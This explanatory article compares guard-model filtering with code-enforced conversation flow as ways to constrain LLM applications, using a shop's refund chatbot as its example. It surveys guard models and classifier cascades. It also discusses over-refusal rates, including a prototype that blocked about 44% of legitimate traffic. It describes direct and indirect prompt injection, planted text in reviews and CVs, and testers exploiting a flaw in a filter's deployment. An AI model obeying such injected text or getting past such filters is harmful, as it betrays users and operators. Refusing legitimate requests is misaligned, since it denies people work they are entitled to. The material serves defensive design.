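# Filtering a language model's inputs and outputs, or controlling the application's flow: how far each can constrain behaviour

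## What developers try to constrain, and two ways of doing it

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing which fragment (a token) is likely to come next and appending one. Companies build products such as support chatbots, email assistants and coding tools on these models, and they usually want the product to do far less than the model could. For example, a shop does not want its support chatbot to discuss elections or give refunds to anyone who asks.

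Developers can train or instruct the model to keep within such limits. They can also constrain it from outside, mainly in two ways. Filters check the messages going in or the replies coming out and block unacceptable ones. Flow control uses ordinary program code to determine which steps, replies or actions are possible at each point in the conversation. The two methods differ in what they can guarantee and in how they handle unexpected phrasing and deliberate attacks.

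### The parts of an application

A shop's support assistant might answer questions about delivery, look up orders, and refund items that customers return within 30 days, up to a fixed sum. When a customer types "where is my parcel?", the application puts the question into a much longer text before it calls the model.

The system prompt comes first. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes it as a plain-language account of what the application is for. Here it would tell the model that it works for a shop and state the refund rules. The conversation so far and the user's new message follow. The application may also search the shop's own documents and paste in passages that seem relevant, such as the delivery policy. These passages are called retrieved text, and the technique is called retrieval-augmented generation.

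The model may reply at once, or it may produce a tool call, which is a request that the application run a function, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. The application runs the function, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. A system that repeats this loop, choosing further tool calls based on earlier results, is an agent. The application shows the final reply to the customer or passes it to another program.

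All of this reaches the model as one stream of text. NIST traces many of the security weaknesses of these applications to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares the problem with an older one in databases. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and badly built sites executed them. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which pass the user's text to the database separately so that it is never interpreted as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it predicts the next token from all the text in front of it, whoever wrote it. David C thinks it very possible that the problem will never be solved as completely as it was in databases.

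### Words, topics and actions

The shop wants to limit the words the assistant uses, the topics it discusses and the actions it takes. The assistant fails on words if it insults a customer or disparages the shop. It fails on topics if it gives a customer advice about heart medication, even if the advice is polite and accurate. It fails on actions if it refunds a lamp that the customer returned after 60 days.

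Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) include a furniture retailer's support chatbot among the ten case studies in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They consider keeping the assistant on the subject of furniture the largest problem in that application. A user who gets it to say something off-topic or embarrassing can publish a screenshot, and in regulated fields such as finance or healthcare the law may restrict what a chatbot says about competitors. They are less concerned about the assistant's actions, because a login can determine whose orders it may act on. A login can enforce that limit, but it can't prevent the assistant from refunding a customer's own order after the deadline.

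The categories also differ in how exactly a developer can state the limit. A refund goes through a function that takes an order number and an amount, so a programmer can write a simple test that compares the days since purchase with 30 and the amount with the ceiling. That test gives the same answer every time. No comparable test exists for "does not disparage the shop" or "stays on the subject of furniture", so someone or something has to read the text and judge. Many of the differences between filters and flow control follow from this.

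### Constraints inside the model and outside it

The most familiar constraints are built into the model. Its maker trains it on examples and on ratings of its answers, so that it tends to refuse harmful requests and follow instructions. In *NeMo Guardrails*, Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) call these constraints embedded rails and note that a developer cannot easily change them once the model is running. By contrast, a developer can rewrite the system prompt in a minute.

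Rebedea and colleagues therefore group prompting with the "programmable" constraints that an application's developer adds. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues instead group it with training, as a model-level defence. Their grouping is more useful for judging what a developer can rely on. A system prompt that forbids late refunds works only if the model follows it, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues hold that neither prompting nor training guarantees this.

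Outside the model, the developer adds components that act whatever the model has learned:

- An input filter checks a message before the language model sees it, and passes, alters or blocks it.
- An output filter checks the model's reply before the user sees it or the application acts on it.
- Flow control leaves it to program code, and not to the model, to determine which steps, replies or actions are possible at each point.

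A filter can be as simple as a list of banned words. More often now it is a guard model, which is a language model or classifier that labels a text as allowed or not.

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a lamp. With filters alone, the input filter checks her message, the model reads it and may request a refund, and the output filter checks what the model produced. If the model requests a refund and both filters allow it, the refund goes through. With flow control, the code identifies the message as a refund request, fetches the date and the price from the shop's records, and makes the payment only if both pass its checks. The model may still write a friendly sentence telling her the result.

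An application's reachable outputs are everything it could say or do, whatever the user types. A filter is meant to catch the bad outputs one by one from the enormous set the model can produce, while flow control allows only a small set that the developer has chosen. With flow control, the application in the refund case cannot issue a payment for a 60-day-old lamp, provided the code has no bugs and the records are correct.

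Another external option is to ask a person to confirm each sensitive step. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this effective in theory, but tired or overloaded people approve things they should not, and the confirmations take up much of the time that automation was meant to save.

### Chatbots before large language models

Chatbot developers have used flow control for longer than filtering. *Rasa* (Bocklisch, Faulkner and colleagues, 2017) describes an open-source toolkit of this older kind, which thousands of developers were already using.

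A Rasa chatbot has two halves. The first turns each message into an intent, which is a label for what the message asks for, such as "request refund", together with details such as a place or a price range. In the recommended set-up it looks up a list of numbers for each word, pools these into one list for the whole sentence, and gives that to a classifier which has learned from sentences the developer labelled by hand. The second half is the dialogue manager, the component that keeps the state of the conversation and picks the next step. It works in a loop:

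1. A tracker records the new intent and details alongside everything that has happened so far.
2. A policy reads that state and picks an action from a predefined list.
3. The application carries out the action, which either sends a message or runs a function.
4. Unless the action was "listen", the policy picks again.

The messages themselves come from templates that the developer wrote in advance.

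The half that picks the action receives only the label and the details, not the customer's words, so the wording can affect the choice only by changing these. The policy can still easily pick the wrong step, because it is a trained classifier that works with probabilities. In a sample training session that Bocklisch and colleagues print, it gives a probability of 0.19 to the correct next step after a greeting (asking how it can help) and 0.12 to waiting in silence. But it cannot pick a step that is missing from the list or compose new text, such as an insult.

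Rebedea and colleagues note that a closed set of intents, states and replies gives the designer tight control but is rigid and takes a lot of human work to build and update. For example, a customer might say that her lamp came with the wrong plug and that she would keep it for a few pounds off. If nobody planned for partial refunds, the classifier still has to choose one of its existing labels, so she gets an answer to a different question.

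It is less clear how well these systems handled differences in wording alone. Bocklisch and colleagues call their intent classifiers "remarkably robust to variations in phrasing" after only a few examples per intent. But they report no rephrasing experiment to support this, and they list the handling of typos and slang among the areas that still need improvement.

When capable language models arrived, researchers asked whether a model could take over the whole job. In *Are Large Language Models All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?*, Hudeček and Dušek (2023) tested five models of that period on tracking what a user wanted and writing the replies, in conversations about things like booking hotels and restaurants. On one standard collection of dialogues, ChatGPT with a few examples in its prompt had the full state of the conversation right at 27% of turns, against 60% for the best specialised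 system. It completed 44% of the dialogues successfully, and 68% when it was given the correct state. These models are long out of date, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The experiment does show that the old division into two parts still works with language models. One component can keep track of the facts of the conversation while another writes the replies, and a developer can choose which of them to entrust to a model.

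### Rephrasing and attack

A constraint has to work when ordinary users phrase the same request in different ways. "I'd like to return this", "refund pls" and "it's not really me, can you take it back?" all make the same request, and a sound constraint treats them alike. Filters and flow control are both weak here because each usually relies on some component to interpret free text. A guard model may block one phrasing and allow another, and an intent classifier may send one to the refund procedure and another to the delivery desk.

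The second is the adversary. Prompt injection is text that makes a model depart from the developer's instructions, and NIST divides it by what the attacker controls. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and controls the messages. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls some of the material the model reads, and the victim is often the user. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where an applicant has no access to the system but writes the CV it reads.

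As long as the shop's assistant retrieves only documents written by the shop's own staff, the attacks it faces come mostly from hostile users. Once the shop adds customers' product reviews to the searchable material, anyone who can post a review can plant text for the assistant to retrieve. Some cases fall between the two, such as when an innocent customer pastes in something from an attacker's website. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues drop the distinction and call everything prompt injection. The distinction is still useful for flow control, because a customer has a right to certain actions on her own order, whereas the author of a review has a right to none.

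An injection can also happen without an attacker. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, describes an employer who puts an instruction in a job advertisement to expose applications written by AI, and an applicant who uses a language model without knowing the instruction is there.

It is hard to say how often attacks succeed in practice. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), practitioners ranked prompt injection first on OWASP's list in August 2026, for the third year in a row, although it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this gap to companies working hard to block such attacks, so that few reach the public databases. That may well be true, but a count of public incidents cannot confirm it. The same list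 moved "excessive agency", which covers damaging actions by models with too many tools or permissions, from sixth place to third.

Researchers therefore rely mostly on experiments, which commonly use two measures. The first is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed, which depends heavily on whether one counts attempts or goals. If an attacker makes ten attempts at each of ten goals, and exactly one attempt per goal succeeds, the rate is 10% by attempts and 100% by goals. The second is how often the system blocks a legitimate request or reply, which is called a false refusal. Developers can easily improve either measure by worsening the other. For example, an assistant that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but also refuses every legitimate request.

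Rebedea and colleagues tested filtering on a set of prompts, half harmful and half helpful. Without filters, gpt-3.5-turbo blocked 93% of the harmful prompts. Adding an input and an output filter raised this to close to 99%, so the attack success rate per attempt fell from about 7% to about 1%. The filtered system also blocked 2% of the helpful prompts.

If the same rates held for a shop that receives 10,000 messages a day, ten of them hostile, about one attack would get through every ten days, and about 200 honest customers would be refused every day. Attacks would probably get through more often than that, because the harmful prompts used to measure the rate came from an existing collection written by people who had never seen these filters. An adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and revises the attempt after each failure, is a much harder test.

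## How filters before and after the model work

A filter can apply a fixed rule, use a classifier trained on examples, or give a guard model the text and a written policy. Developers can place any of these filters before or after the language model.

### Word lists, classifiers and written policies

The simplest filter looks for banned words, or for patterns such as sixteen digits in a row, which may be a card number. It checks one message and returns a match or no match. A programmer can predict exactly what it will do, and it takes almost no computing power. The shop could use a pattern to remove card numbers from customers' messages before the model reads them, because card numbers have a fixed form.

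Harmful text has no fixed form, so matching words is an unreliable way to catch it. A list that bans "shoot" blocks a customer who needs a lamp for a photo shoot, and it passes a threat that avoids the word. Classifiers that learn from examples can also flag words regardless of context. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes false alarms on "coke" when it means the drink and on "kill the lights".

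A trained classifier learns from texts that people or other models have labelled as acceptable or not. It returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, and sometimes a category such as "violence". According to *ProGuard* (2025), companies first offered such classifiers as proprietary services, including OpenAI Moderation and Perspective. Developers later released open guard models such as LlamaGuard and WildGuard, which anyone can download and inspect.

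Most open guard models are language models retrained to give verdicts on text, and they can read more than one message. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard reads the conversation so far, then judges the user's latest message or the assistant's latest reply. This helps when a customer writes "and how would I do that?", which is unclear without the earlier messages.

These models learn general categories of harm. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists nine, including violence, sexual content, self-harm and copyright violation. None of them covers a support assistant that recommends a competitor's lamp. The shop would need a guard model that accepts a written policy along with the text to catch this. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two such open models, which reason about the developer's policy to label the text. The shop could write a rule that replies may cover only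 its furniture, orders and deliveries, and could later change the rule without retraining the model.

Reasoning is slow because the guard model writes out a long argument before its verdict. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a much smaller guard model that also reads a policy but returns its score in a single token. The paper compares the two approaches by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful texts that the guard flags). On its test of how well guards adapt to new policies, Shieldstral scored 91.3% and the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1%. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* describes a model that lets developers switch reasoning off for standard categories and on for complicated policies.

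Filtering by a written policy is more flexible than training a classifier, but not always more accurate. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports OpenAI's caveat that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks. So a shop with a large archive of labelled chats may be better off training a classifier, but a new shop has no such chats to train on and has to rely on a written policy.

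### Turning a score into a decision

A classifier gives each message a score, and the application blocks the message if the score is above a threshold. Suppose the classifier gives "where is my parcel?" a score of 0.02 and an angry complaint 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 blocks only the complaint, while a threshold of 0.8 lets both messages through. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more legitimate ones. The developer can avoid both missing harmful messages and blocking legitimate ones only if the classifier scores every harmful message above every legitimate one, and no classifier for free text does that. Rewording a message without changing its meaning can also move its score across the threshold.

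Qwen3Guard gives developers a coarse version of this choice. It labels each text safe, controversial or unsafe, and the developer either blocks controversial texts (strict mode) or lets them pass (loose mode). Which mode works better depends on how harm is defined. On a collection of prompts called Aegis, the 4-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 90.8 in strict mode and 76.3 in loose mode. On a collection from OpenAI, it has an F1 of 68.3 in strict mode and 80.7 in loose mode. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* attributes this difference to Aegis's stricter labelling policy. A good result on a public benchmark is therefore of little use to the shop until it has labelled some of its own messages.

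Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published how it set thresholds for a pair of filters. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tried combinations of thresholds for an input and an output classifier. They kept the combinations that met three limits on false refusals:

- at most 0.5 percentage points more refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations;
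- at most 5% on single-turn messages from WildChat;
- at most 5 points more on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

Among the combinations that remained, they chose the one that caught the most attacks.

Without such limits, an earlier prototype that Sharma and colleagues tuned to withstand attack would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They then added many more examples of harmless content to the training data and recalibrated the thresholds, which lowered the false-refusal rate to about 1.74% with the same definition of forbidden content. A version that covered only chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations.

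### What each position can reveal

An input filter runs before the model does any computation or requests any tool call. It also processes the user's request, which can reveal a purpose that would not be apparent from the reply. But it has to predict what the model will answer.

That guess can go wrong in both directions. Lenin and colleagues give the example of an ordinary question about pesticide toxicity whose answer, several paragraphs in, turns into instructions for making a poison. The request was harmless, so only an output filter could have caught the problem. Someone may also ask how to commit arson and receive a refusal, or an explanation of how investigators trace a fire. An input filter would block that request even though the reply was harmless.

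This may explain why the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* found, across public datasets, that people who label such texts disagree more about requests than about replies. It hypothesises that some labellers let a borderline question pass because they trust the model to answer it safely, while others would rather block it before it reaches the model.

The output filter has a further advantage when the application retrieves documents. An input filter that checks only the customer's message misses any text the application adds afterwards, such as a product review. The developer could run the input filter on the review too, but even without that step, an output filter checks whatever the review causes the model to write.

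An output filter that reads only the reply can misjudge it because the filter doesn't see the question. "Sure, here is the recipe" may be about soup or explosives. The early output filter by Rebedea and colleagues had this weakness. It showed a language model only the reply and asked, "Is this output legal, ethical and not harmful to any person?" Newer guards usually read the request too. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), for example, takes a prompt and, if the developer supplies them, an image, a reply and a policy. It returns one label for the user's input and another for the reply.

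A filter before or after the model can't use facts that are missing from the text. If the model requests a £40 refund on a lamp, the output filter can read the order number and the amount, but it can't detect that the customer returned the lamp after 60 days unless the application fetches the date. Lenin and colleagues exclude tool calls from the scope of their guard, except where the calls appear as text in the reply.

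### Checking a reply while the model writes it

Most chat applications show a reply as the model generates it, a practice called streaming. *NExT-Guard* (2026) notes that many guard models, including the widely used LlamaGuard and WildGuard, judge only complete texts. A developer who uses one must either make customers wait for the whole reply or show them unchecked text.

A streaming guard scores the partial reply after every token and stops the model when the score gets too high. This is harder because, as Lenin and colleagues point out, the opening words of an answer about making a compound might lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. If the guard stops the model early, it will cut off legitimate explanations, but if it waits, some harmful text will reach the screen.

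Scoring every token also creates hundreds of chances for a false alarm in a single reply, so developers require more than one moderately high score before flagging it. Qwen3Guard's streaming version flags a reply only when two tokens in a row look unsafe. HaloGuard 2.0 flags a reply after two consecutive scores of at least 0.70, or after a single score of at least 0.975. The single-score rule is meant to catch harmful answers only a few words long.

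Working with partial text makes a guard somewhat less accurate. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* puts the average loss at about two points of F1 compared with the version that reads whole replies. For the same report, people marked the sentence where each of 813 replies first became unsafe or controversial, and the guard's first alarm fell in that sentence in nearly 86% of cases. When the text also included the model's reasoning, which tends to be long and untidy, the guard raised the alarm within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

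A filter works only if the rest of the application acts when the filter flags something. During Anthropic's tests of its prototype, one participant seemed to have beaten the classifiers on every question. Sharma and colleagues traced the result to a deployment error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the reply.

### An early test of two filters

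The 2023 filtering test by Rebedea and colleagues covered gpt-3.5-turbo and an older model, text-davinci-003, whose results show more clearly what the filters contributed. The researchers used 100 harmful and 100 helpful prompts, and chose the harmful ones at random from those rated highest for provoking bad replies. The filter was a language model given a yes/no question about the user's message and later another about the reply.

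| Set-up | Harmful prompts blocked | Helpful prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 alone | 24% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003 with input filter | 87% | 3% |
| text-davinci-003 with both filters | 97% | 5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo alone | 93% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo with both filters | about 99% | 2% |

Here "blocked" includes cases where the model itself declined to answer. The filters made a large difference with text-davinci-003, which answered three quarters of the harmful prompts without them. They made much less difference with gpt-3.5-turbo, which answered far fewer of those prompts to begin with.

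Both models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how a current model would behave. They are also imprecise, because each percentage is based on 100 prompts. A filter that blocks 5 of 100 helpful prompts could have a true false-refusal rate from about 2% to 11%.

### Why rare harm matters

A test set in which half the prompts are harmful makes a filter look better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones than it will be in use. In the test of text-davinci-003 with both filters, the system blocked 102 prompts, 97 of them harmful. Anyone reading the blocked prompts would have concluded that the filters were nearly always right.

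At the same rates, a service that receives 100,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, would block 97 of the harmful messages (97%) and 4,995 of the 99,900 legitimate ones (5%). Fewer than 2% of the 5,092 blocked messages would be harmful, so a staff reviewer would read about 52 for each harmful one.

The filters' rates are the same in both cases, but the base rate, the share of all messages that are harmful, is different. For even half of the blocked messages to be harmful, the developer would have to cut false refusals to about 0.1%. That is why Anthropic's engineers argue over tenths of a percentage point. It also suggests that the shop should be careful about how it responds to a block. It can reasonably ask a blocked customer to rephrase, but if it closed her account, it would nearly always be punishing someone whose message was harmless.

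### When two filters miss the same message

Two filters in a row seem to promise very low miss rates. If each misses 10% of harmful cases, it is tempting to multiply and conclude that the pair misses 1%. The correct formula is:

P(both miss) = P(input filter misses) × P(output filter misses, given that the input filter missed)

The second factor is 10% only if the filters' errors are independent, so that a case the input filter missed is no harder than average for the output filter. If the output filter misses half of the cases that the input filter missed, the pair misses 5%. If both filters miss the same cases, the pair misses 10%, the same as the input filter alone.

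In the 2023 test, 13 harmful prompts got past the input filter and text-davinci-003's own refusals. The output filter stopped 10 of them and missed 3 (23%). Rebedea and colleagues don't report how the output filter performs on its own, so one can't tell whether those 13 were harder than average.

Their two filters are likely to share errors. Both use a language model to judge text, and a model that misses a harmful request may well miss the answer to it. Filters trained on the same examples will tend to have the same gaps, and unusual phrasing may cause both to make mistakes.

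A second filter helps more if it works differently from the first. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared three filters on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about weapons. Two were classifiers they had built from separate language models, and the third was a probe, a small calculation on the numbers inside the protected model. The two classifiers' scores agreed with each other more closely than the probe's scores agreed with the larger classifier's. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, although the probe takes almost no computation to run.

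Shared errors are less of a problem for legitimate messages. If two filters each wrongly block 3% of these messages, together they block about 5.9% when their errors are independent, but only 3% when they block the same messages.

### How Anthropic builds its classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers guard against the narrow but serious danger of someone using a model to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids purifying restricted chemicals. Including permitted content teaches the classifier that chemistry itself is harmless.

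The developers then turn the list into training data:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests that span the categories, and both harmful and harmless replies to them.
2. Other programs rewrite these texts by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known methods of attack.
3. A language model invents further attacks.
4. The developers add large collections of ordinary, harmless conversations.

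When a new threat appears, developers can edit the constitution and generate new examples instead of waiting for people to collect and label them. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers, more data and more kinds of rewriting all helped the filters catch more attacks at the same rate of false refusals.

In the 2025 design, one classifier reads the input and another reads only the reply. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. During training, the developers gradually switch from judging each token's score to judging the highest score so far, which matches real use, where the application can't take back a decision to stop. Together, the classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

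The 2026 successor fixes a weakness that the company's testers had exploited, the output classifier's inability to read the request. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the input first, then checks the reply in small batches, using the whole conversation as context. The new filter was harder to get past but took about 50% more computation than the older design.

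They then reduce the computation with a cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes about 10% of the traffic to a larger one. Because the small classifier can only send an exchange for closer inspection, it can raise many false alarms without refusing anyone. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a quick first check rejected most of the candidates.

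In the final version, a linear probe replaces the small classifier. While a language model processes a token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

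Each label used to train the probe covers a whole exchange, but a harmful reply may begin harmlessly. If a harmful and a harmless reply share the same opening, ordinary training pushes the probe's score for that opening towards 0.5. The developers therefore give most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, which lets it score the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that one stray high score doesn't cause a reply to be flagged.

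The probe reads every exchange and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues compared the stages of this development as follows, with the computation of the older design set at 100:

| Design | Computation | Production traffic refused |
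|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The paper's fortyfold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier. Compared with the older design, the reduction is about 29-fold. The paper also compares its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but its own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of messages. By that comparison, most of the improvement was in compute and resistance to attack. Still, 0.05% is about 50 refusals in 100,000 messages, which few customers would notice.

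The shop could copy only part of this. A probe needs the model's activations, which a company can read if it runs an open model itself but usually can't if it rents one over the internet. *ADTGuard* (2026) describes a detector that reads the protected model's activations across several layers and over the course of the reply, and reports results competitive with those of separate guard models.

### How developers train open guard models

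Open guard models are also trained largely on text generated by other models. Qwen3Guard's training set has more than 1.19 million examples, about 59% of them replies. Models with safety training rarely produce unsafe replies, so the developers took unsafe replies from models without that training. They also wrote pairs of similarly worded requests, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, to stop the guard from treating "make" as a sign of danger. They combined labels from several Qwen models by voting, and the results agreed closely with a small set that people had labelled.

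The mix of training examples affects how strict the guard is. When its developers doubled the share of safe examples, the guard began to pass borderline texts it had previously flagged. A developer who downloads such a model inherits some of its maker's choices about strictness, whatever threshold she sets.

For the streaming version, the developers also had to find where each unsafe reply became harmful. They cut the reply off after each token and had other models continue it several times. They marked a token as the start of the harm if at least 85% of the continuations from that point were unsafe or controversial and a separate model judged the text up to that point unsafe by itself.

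In the first training set that Lenin and colleagues at the company Astroware AI used for HaloGuard 2.0, 98% of the unsafe replies were harmful from the first token. A guard could therefore score well by judging the request and ignoring the reply. To check for this, they gave the guard pairs of replies to the same request, one safe and one unsafe. It judged both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs.

The developers then trained the guard further on 106,043 replies that targeted its mistakes. About half of the unsafe replies began harmlessly and became unsafe later. They then averaged the parameters of the old and new versions. The average F1 on six English benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell by 38%. These are the developers' own figures, but the failure they found matters to anyone who buys an output filter. A guard that judges only the request does the job of an input filter,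 and a standard benchmark may not reveal this.

The finished guard has 0.8 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. When it checks 64 replies at once on one NVIDIA H100, a common chip for running language models, it takes 0.37 milliseconds per token of each reply. Checking a 500-token reply would therefore take less than a fifth of a second.

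## How an application can control the course of a conversation

Flow control can use facts that a filter doesn't see, such as the date of a purchase. In pseudocode, which is a plain outline of a program, the shop's refund procedure might be:

```
flow refund
    start when the customer asks for a refund
    get the order number from the customer
    look up the order in the shop's records
    if the purchase was more than 30 days ago:
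        refuse and give the time limit as the reason
    else if the price is above the ceiling:
        pass the conversation to a member of staff
    else:
        pay the refund and confirm it
```

Each time a customer writes, the application has to settle what the message means, what to do next and how to word the reply. Designs differ in how much of this they leave to the language model:

| Design | Meaning of the message | Next step | Wording of the reply |
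|---|---|---|---|
| Flow described only in the prompt | Model | Model | Model |
| Flow enforced by code, free wording | Model | Code, if a flow matches | Model |
| Flow enforced by code, pre-written replies | Model | Code | Developer, in advance |

The model interprets the message in all three, because customers write free text.

### A flow described only in the prompt

The loosest design needs almost no programming. The developer pastes the refund procedure into the system prompt and gives the model functions for looking up orders and paying refunds. NVIDIA's *LLM Flows*, a tutorial for the NeMo Guardrails toolkit, builds a small assistant of this kind that talks about cars. Its program waits for a message, gives the model a plain-language description of the task and the user's question, and returns the model's reply.

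If a customer asks for a refund on the 60-day-old lamp, the model has to request the order record, count the days, apply the time limit and refuse. If it skips a step or miscounts and calls the refund function, the application issues the refund. If she asks which party to vote for, the model may decline because the prompt restricts it to furniture, or it may answer.

The advantage is that the model can respond to requests nobody planned for. The customer who asks for a few pounds off in exchange for keeping her lamp gets an answer to her question, but she may also get a discount that the shop never agreed to.

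In *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning*, Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues (2024) reject this design for business use. They want an application to carry out its procedures reliably and don't think it should depend on a language model to remember a list of steps and conditions.

### A procedure that guides the model's planning

A developer can make the model plan more carefully while still letting it choose each step. *ChatSOP* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) does this with a standard operating procedure represented as a graph. Each point in the graph is an action the assistant can take or a state the user can be in, and the connections show what may follow what. For example, the assistant must verify a customer's details and then have her create a password before it activates her credit card.

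A language model draws the graph's connections before the conversation starts, using a description of the task. This saves the developer work, but an error in the graph affects every conversation that follows it. Li and colleagues warn that any change to the correct graph will make the system do the task wrongly. GPT-4o drafted the procedures and dialogues for their test collection. Reviewers judged 91% of a sample correct before experts edited the drafts, and 98% afterwards. A shop that used this method would be wise to have someone check the refund graph.

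During the conversation, the system chooses each action with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries out possible continuations before committing to one. It repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the present state of the conversation, it follows the most promising branch of continuations it has already explored.
2. It adds possible next actions at the end of that branch.
3. It simulates how the conversation might go from there.
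4. It uses the result to update the value of every action along the branch.

In the first step, the system picks the action with the highest score:

score = estimated value + w × √(ln(visits to this point) / visits to this action)

The second term favours actions the search has rarely tried, and the constant w sets how strongly. Suppose the search has passed through this point in the conversation ten times. It tried asking for the order number eight times, with an estimated value of 0.7, and asking what is wrong with the lamp twice, with an estimated value of 0.6. With w = 1, the scores are about 1.24 and 1.67, so the search next tries asking about the lamp, although that action's estimated value is slightly lower.

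The procedure guides which actions the search adds and simulates, but the model still infers the customer's state and writes the reply. The search can also choose the wrong action. Llama3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, reached an action accuracy of 78.35% with this method, and the 8-billion-parameter version reached 46.85%. If errors were independent, the larger model would get all the actions right in about 38% of refunds that needed four in a row. Li and colleagues also report a 27.95% gain in action accuracy over a baseline that used GPT-3.5. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do much better, but nothing in the design forces the right action.

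The search favours actions that bring the conversation closer to its goal, so if the customer asked about an election, the assistant would probably steer her back to her refund, though this isn't guaranteed either.

### How NeMo Guardrails enforces a flow

When a developer has written a flow for a situation, NeMo Guardrails follows that flow instead of letting the model choose the next step. Developers write flows in Colang, a language that mixes English with Python syntax. A Colang script names the kinds of message a user may send and the kinds of reply the assistant may give, and connects them in flows that can also run functions.

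NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide* describes three stages between a user's message and the reply:

1. The program searches the developer's example messages for the five most similar to the new one. It puts them in a prompt with their labels and asks the model to label the new message.
2. If one of the developer's flows matches the label, the program takes the next step from that flow. Otherwise, it asks the model for the next step.
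3. If the next step is to say something, the program asks the model to write the message. The prompt contains similar examples and any relevant passages from the application's documents.

The label is a canonical form, a short phrase such as "request refund". It plays the same role as an intent in an older chatbot, but the model can go beyond the developer's list and make up a new phrase for an unexpected request.

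Suppose the customer writes "it's not really me, can you take it back?" The model labels this "request refund", which starts the shop's flow, and the flow prompts her for the order number. The program needs only the number from her reply, which the model can extract. NVIDIA's *Extract User-provided Values* shows how to write the instruction for this. The code then looks up the order, finds that she bought the lamp 60 days ago, and moves to the step "inform refund refused". After each step, the program checks for another and stops if there is none.

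The model has labelled the message, copied out the order number and worded the refusal, but the code determines whether the shop pays. If the model copies the wrong number, the code checks the wrong order, so the code should also check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer.

The model's wording can still cause trouble. Rebedea and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random each choice of token is, to zero when the model writes labels and next steps. For replies they set it to 0.7 or 1, so two customers in the same situation may get different messages. If the program tells the model to refuse a refund, the model could still write that the shop has made an exception and the money is on its way. The shop wouldn't pay the refund, but the customer would have a written promise of one. A developer can add instructions about the wording, as NVIDIA's *Bot Message Instructions*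 explains, but these go into the prompt and the model may not follow them.

### When no flow matches

NeMo Guardrails is designed to let the model choose the next step when no flow applies, which avoids the rigidity of older chatbots. Rebedea and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant whose developer wrote a flow for booking bus tickets. If a customer wants a flight, the model should produce a similar flow for flights.

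Colang 1.0 implements this as a flow that responds to every user message by prompting the model for the next step. This flow has a priority of 0.9, while the developer's flows have a priority of 1 by default, so it takes effect only when none of them specifies a next step. The prompt includes the five most relevant flows as examples.

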